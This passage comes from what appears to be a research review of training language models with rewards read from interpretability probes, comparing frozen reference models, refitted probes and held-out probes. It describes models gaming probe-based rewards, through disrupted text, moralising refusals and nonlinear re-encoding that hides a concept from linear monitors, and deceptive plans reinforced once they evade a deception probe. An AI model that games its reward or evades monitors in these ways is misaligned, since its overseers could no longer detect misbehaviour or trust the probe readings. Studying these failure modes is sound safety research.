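| Corrections and retractions resolved false claims | 13 |

Only the first part is a change in what the model writes without help. Much of the second part doesn't require training on the reward, since Goodfire reports that placing corrections in the untrained model's answers gave a reduction of 24.9 points.

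The probes also seemed to keep working after training. The researchers used the reward probes to choose among the 32 proposals, first on the reference model's activations and then on the trained model's, and the share of false claims that the model fixed or retracted was essentially the same. That is encouraging, but the comparison used one training run. It also wouldn't have detected a shift of the same amount in every score, because choosing the best of 32 depends only on how the scores rank.

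A copy can still cause trouble inside the reference model, even if no representation there drifts. Suppose the probe gives some weight to a second representation that agrees with truth on the fitting examples but responds to tone in unusual text. The trained network can learn to write such text and be rewarded for false statements. Goodfire found that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probe in this case, but says this might change with further optimisation.

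A frozen reference model also doesn't update when the trained network's concept improves. Suppose it represents "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, and the trained network later learns that the capital is Canberra. The reward would still be based on the old mistake. Developers could periodically replace the reference model with a newer version, but each replacement would include any drift since the last one, so they would need to repeat the refit and swap tests each time.

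### The harmfulness experiment

Fel and colleagues compared this approach with continuously updated probes, using the internal score as the whole reward. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its tendency to refuse removed. One method fitted a new probe after every update and sent a gradient through its score. The other used the difference between the averages for harmful and safe answers, and no gradient passed through its score. The team read this difference either in the frozen reference model or in the model being trained. In the latter case, they recalculated it after every update.

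The table gives harmfulness scores from 0 to 1 on prompts the team didn't use to select the model versions. Each cell gives Mistral's score, then Llama's.

| Training signal | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Original probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 / 0.72 | 98% / 98% | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Updated probe, attached score | 0.21 / 0.30 | 98% / 90% | 0.64 / 0.52 |
| Recalculated difference, detached score in the trained model | 0.01 / 0.02 | 80% / 80% | 0.84 / 0.85 |
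| Fixed difference, frozen reference model | 0.01 / 0.03 | 80% / 86% | 0.84 / 0.85 |

The frozen reference model did much better than the attached probe on harmfulness and on keeping the original probe accurate, though models trained with it refused more safe requests. A detached score read in the changing network did about equally well. In these runs, the improvement came mainly from removing the gradient through the score, and freezing the reference model added little.

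Two controls support this. With an attached score, the original probe's AUC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the team refitted the training probe. When the team used the same kind of probe as a detached reward, the original probe's AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. In another pair of runs, the team started with a loss read in the frozen reference model and added a gradient through a probe on the trained model's own activations. The original probe's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama.

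Each setting was run only once, and the runs measured harmfulness, which may behave differently from truth. Longer training also exposed the weakness that freezing can't remove, as the models began to write long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low for harmfulness but weren't useful answers.

### Refitting the readout during training

Developers can let the network change and keep refitting the probe to it, instead of freezing the reference model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested this with an attached score. Its "frozen" probes had fixed weights but read the changing network, so they lacked the protection of a frozen reference model. Training soon reduced the loss from these probes to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40.

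Behaviour did improve with updated probes. After each change to the model, the researchers ran the same labelled texts through it and adjusted the probes to the new activations. On a test of whether Qwen3-14B contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with a set of 16. After training, new linear probes still detected dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 and harmfulness with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the values before training.

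But the harmfulness score could improve even when the answers weren't good. The models reinterpreted requests as harmless ones or wrote disrupted text, and almost never refused openly. Disrupted text made up a large share of Mistral's answers. The honesty runs didn't have this problem.

The two-number model shows how refitting could limit a copy's influence. Suppose h1 and h2 have independent errors with a variance of 1, and tone leaks into h2 with strength q. If tone and truth are unrelated in the labelled texts, the most accurate weight on h2 is

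c2 = 1/(2 + q²)

With refitting, the copy's weight c2 starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.09 at q = 3. An attached score pushes the copy in proportion to c2, so the drift slows as c2 falls. The tone that reaches the reward is c2 · q, which peaks at about 0.35 when q is 1.4 and then declines. Without refitting, c2 stays at 0.5 and the tone in the reward reaches 1.5 at q = 3.

Refitting the probe protects against drift only where the labels reveal it. If the true statements in the labelled set also sound confident, refitting puts more weight on the copy as the copy starts to encode tone. Refitting also does little about a uniform offset, because it changes only the probe's constant and leaves its weight on h2, so the next updates can push the copy again.

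The main objection to refitting is that it could teach the network to make the concept unreadable to any linear probe. The network can evade a fixed probe by moving the concept to another direction, where a new probe can find it, but refitting the probe as the concept moves removes that option. In a small network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly found the direction that carried an unwanted concept and projected it out, and the outcome depended on how often they did this.

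When refits were at least 20 steps apart, the network rebuilt a linear version of the concept each time. With refits every 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the concept's variance, but a nonlinear probe explained 99%. The network still used the concept, and its accuracy was 0.80, close to the best possible 0.806.

The new encoding was roughly the concept multiplied by another feature. If s is truth and c is an unrelated feature, both +1 or −1, then the product s·c averages zero for both true and false statements. A linear probe on the product can't detect s, but a later layer that also has c can recover s by multiplying by c again. When the researchers removed the nonlinear layer above the projection, the encoding still formed, but accuracy fell to 0.50 because the network couldn't decode it.

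Refitting can fail this way, but this is weak evidence about a truth reward, because a truth reward doesn't withhold a concept from prediction as the projection does. Nonlinear probes also found little extra in the harmfulness runs, even when the researchers refitted the training probe after every update. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* treats its results as evidence against a general ban on training with interpretability tools, and agrees with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, that the question needs more experiments. Its runs are evidence against the claim that such training always makes a concept unreadable, but they don't show whether prediction used the representation that the new probes found.

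A commenter on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* suggested also letting the gradient flow through the fitting procedure, so that the training step accounts for how the probe will change. For example, if the readout is the difference between average activations on true and false statements, moving both averages by the same amount gains nothing. The commenter acknowledged that the network might still encode the distinction in a nonlinear form.

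### Several probes, and probes held in reserve

Another approach is to train on several probes and hold others out to check the result. If the probes have different weaknesses, a change that causes errors in one may not cause errors in the rest. Wehner and Fritz tested this by reducing toxicity in Gemma-3-1B, a small language model without alignment training.

In their first method, the original model wrote five responses to each prompt, and either a text classifier or the probes chose the least and most toxic. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the less toxic response. The probes read activations only to build this dataset, before any weights changed, so this reward also came from a fixed model. The second row in the table below is for one probe, and the third is for the average score of ten.

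| Source of preferences | Toxic responses | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of probes fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic responses 23% of the time. Training on probe scores reduced toxicity slightly less than training with the classifier, but left it easier to detect. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing responses by their probe scores creates training pressure to preserve what the probes read. They ran each condition once and describe the results as noisy, so the differences between rows may not replicate.

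Their second method trained the model directly on toxic comments and sent a gradient through the probes. Ordinary training raised toxicity to 38%, and adding one probe or ten reduced this only to 35%. The probes used in training were slightly less accurate afterwards, with AUCs of 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 after ordinary training. Probes refitted after training reached 0.957 to 0.973. Refitting worked about as well as having many probes, so the researchers conclude that extra probes have little practical benefit when refitting is possible.

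This approach could fail because all the probes may read the copy. If ten probes all give h1 and h2 equal weight, so does their average, and the push on the copy is unchanged. Wehner and Fritz's probes pointed in rather different directions, but they may still have read the same representations of toxicity, since fitting each probe on different examples mainly varies its errors. Held-out probes that also read the copy would drift along with the training probe, so their agreement with it wouldn't rule out drift.

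It would be better to choose held-out probes by what they depend on. One probe could read the representation that passed the swap test, and another could use a different layer or a separate model. A different layer may not be enough, though, because training at one layer damaged probes at many others in the harmfulness runs.

Zvi Mowshowitz's rule is never to use what he calls the "most forbidden technique", which is training on a tool that one needs for finding misbehaviour. Holding some probes back from training follows the reasoning behind the rule without banning every internal reward, but it works only if those probes don't fail together with the ones used in training.

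### Updating beliefs only by prediction error

Byrnes's idea that rewards should not directly rewrite beliefs rests on a simplified picture of the brain, in which beliefs and desires learn from different signals. Beliefs change when predictions are wrong. Rewards change desires, which are a learned function that uses beliefs to score plans. A reward could therefore be based on what an interpretability tool reads from the beliefs, but it would train only the desires.

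In the two-number model, h1 and h2 would both belong to the beliefs. The reward would change how the system acts on them, but the speed of m2 would no longer include the term λc2. The beliefs could still improve, unlike those of a frozen reference model. If the network learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, its representation of truth could change, and the reward would change with it.

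On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction to his post. Suppose a probe penalises deception, and the system already has one deceptive plan that triggers the probe and another that doesn't. If the system happens to use the second plan, the reward makes it more likely to do so again, even though the reward won't create that plan by changing beliefs directly. A plan that only partly evades the probe could also earn some reward and lead the system towards one that evades it fully. He still thinks this approach is much less obviously doomed than ordinary training of a language model against a probe.

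A copy would create the same vulnerability, because if h2 already rates some confident false statements as true, the reward can favour those statements even if h2 doesn't change. Separate updates also don't preserve h2. If prediction doesn't use it, ordinary learning may change it as a side effect, so the readout would still need to be tied to h1.

The harder problem is that a transformer has no obvious boundary between beliefs and desires. A commenter suggested gradient routing, which restricts each training signal to chosen weights, so that the internal reward would update only the weights responsible for desires. A crude version might let the reward change only the layers after the probe, while prediction continued to train the earlier ones. The reward could then no longer directly change the activations the probe reads on a given text. It could still change what the model writes, and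 if the model later trained on its own text, the earlier layers could change indirectly.

The commenter didn't claim that suitable weights exist or that developers could create them without making the model less capable. It is also unclear whether the separation has to begin in pretraining or whether interpretability tools could find it afterwards. The commenter also worried that even a successful separation might indirectly lead to optimising against the probe.
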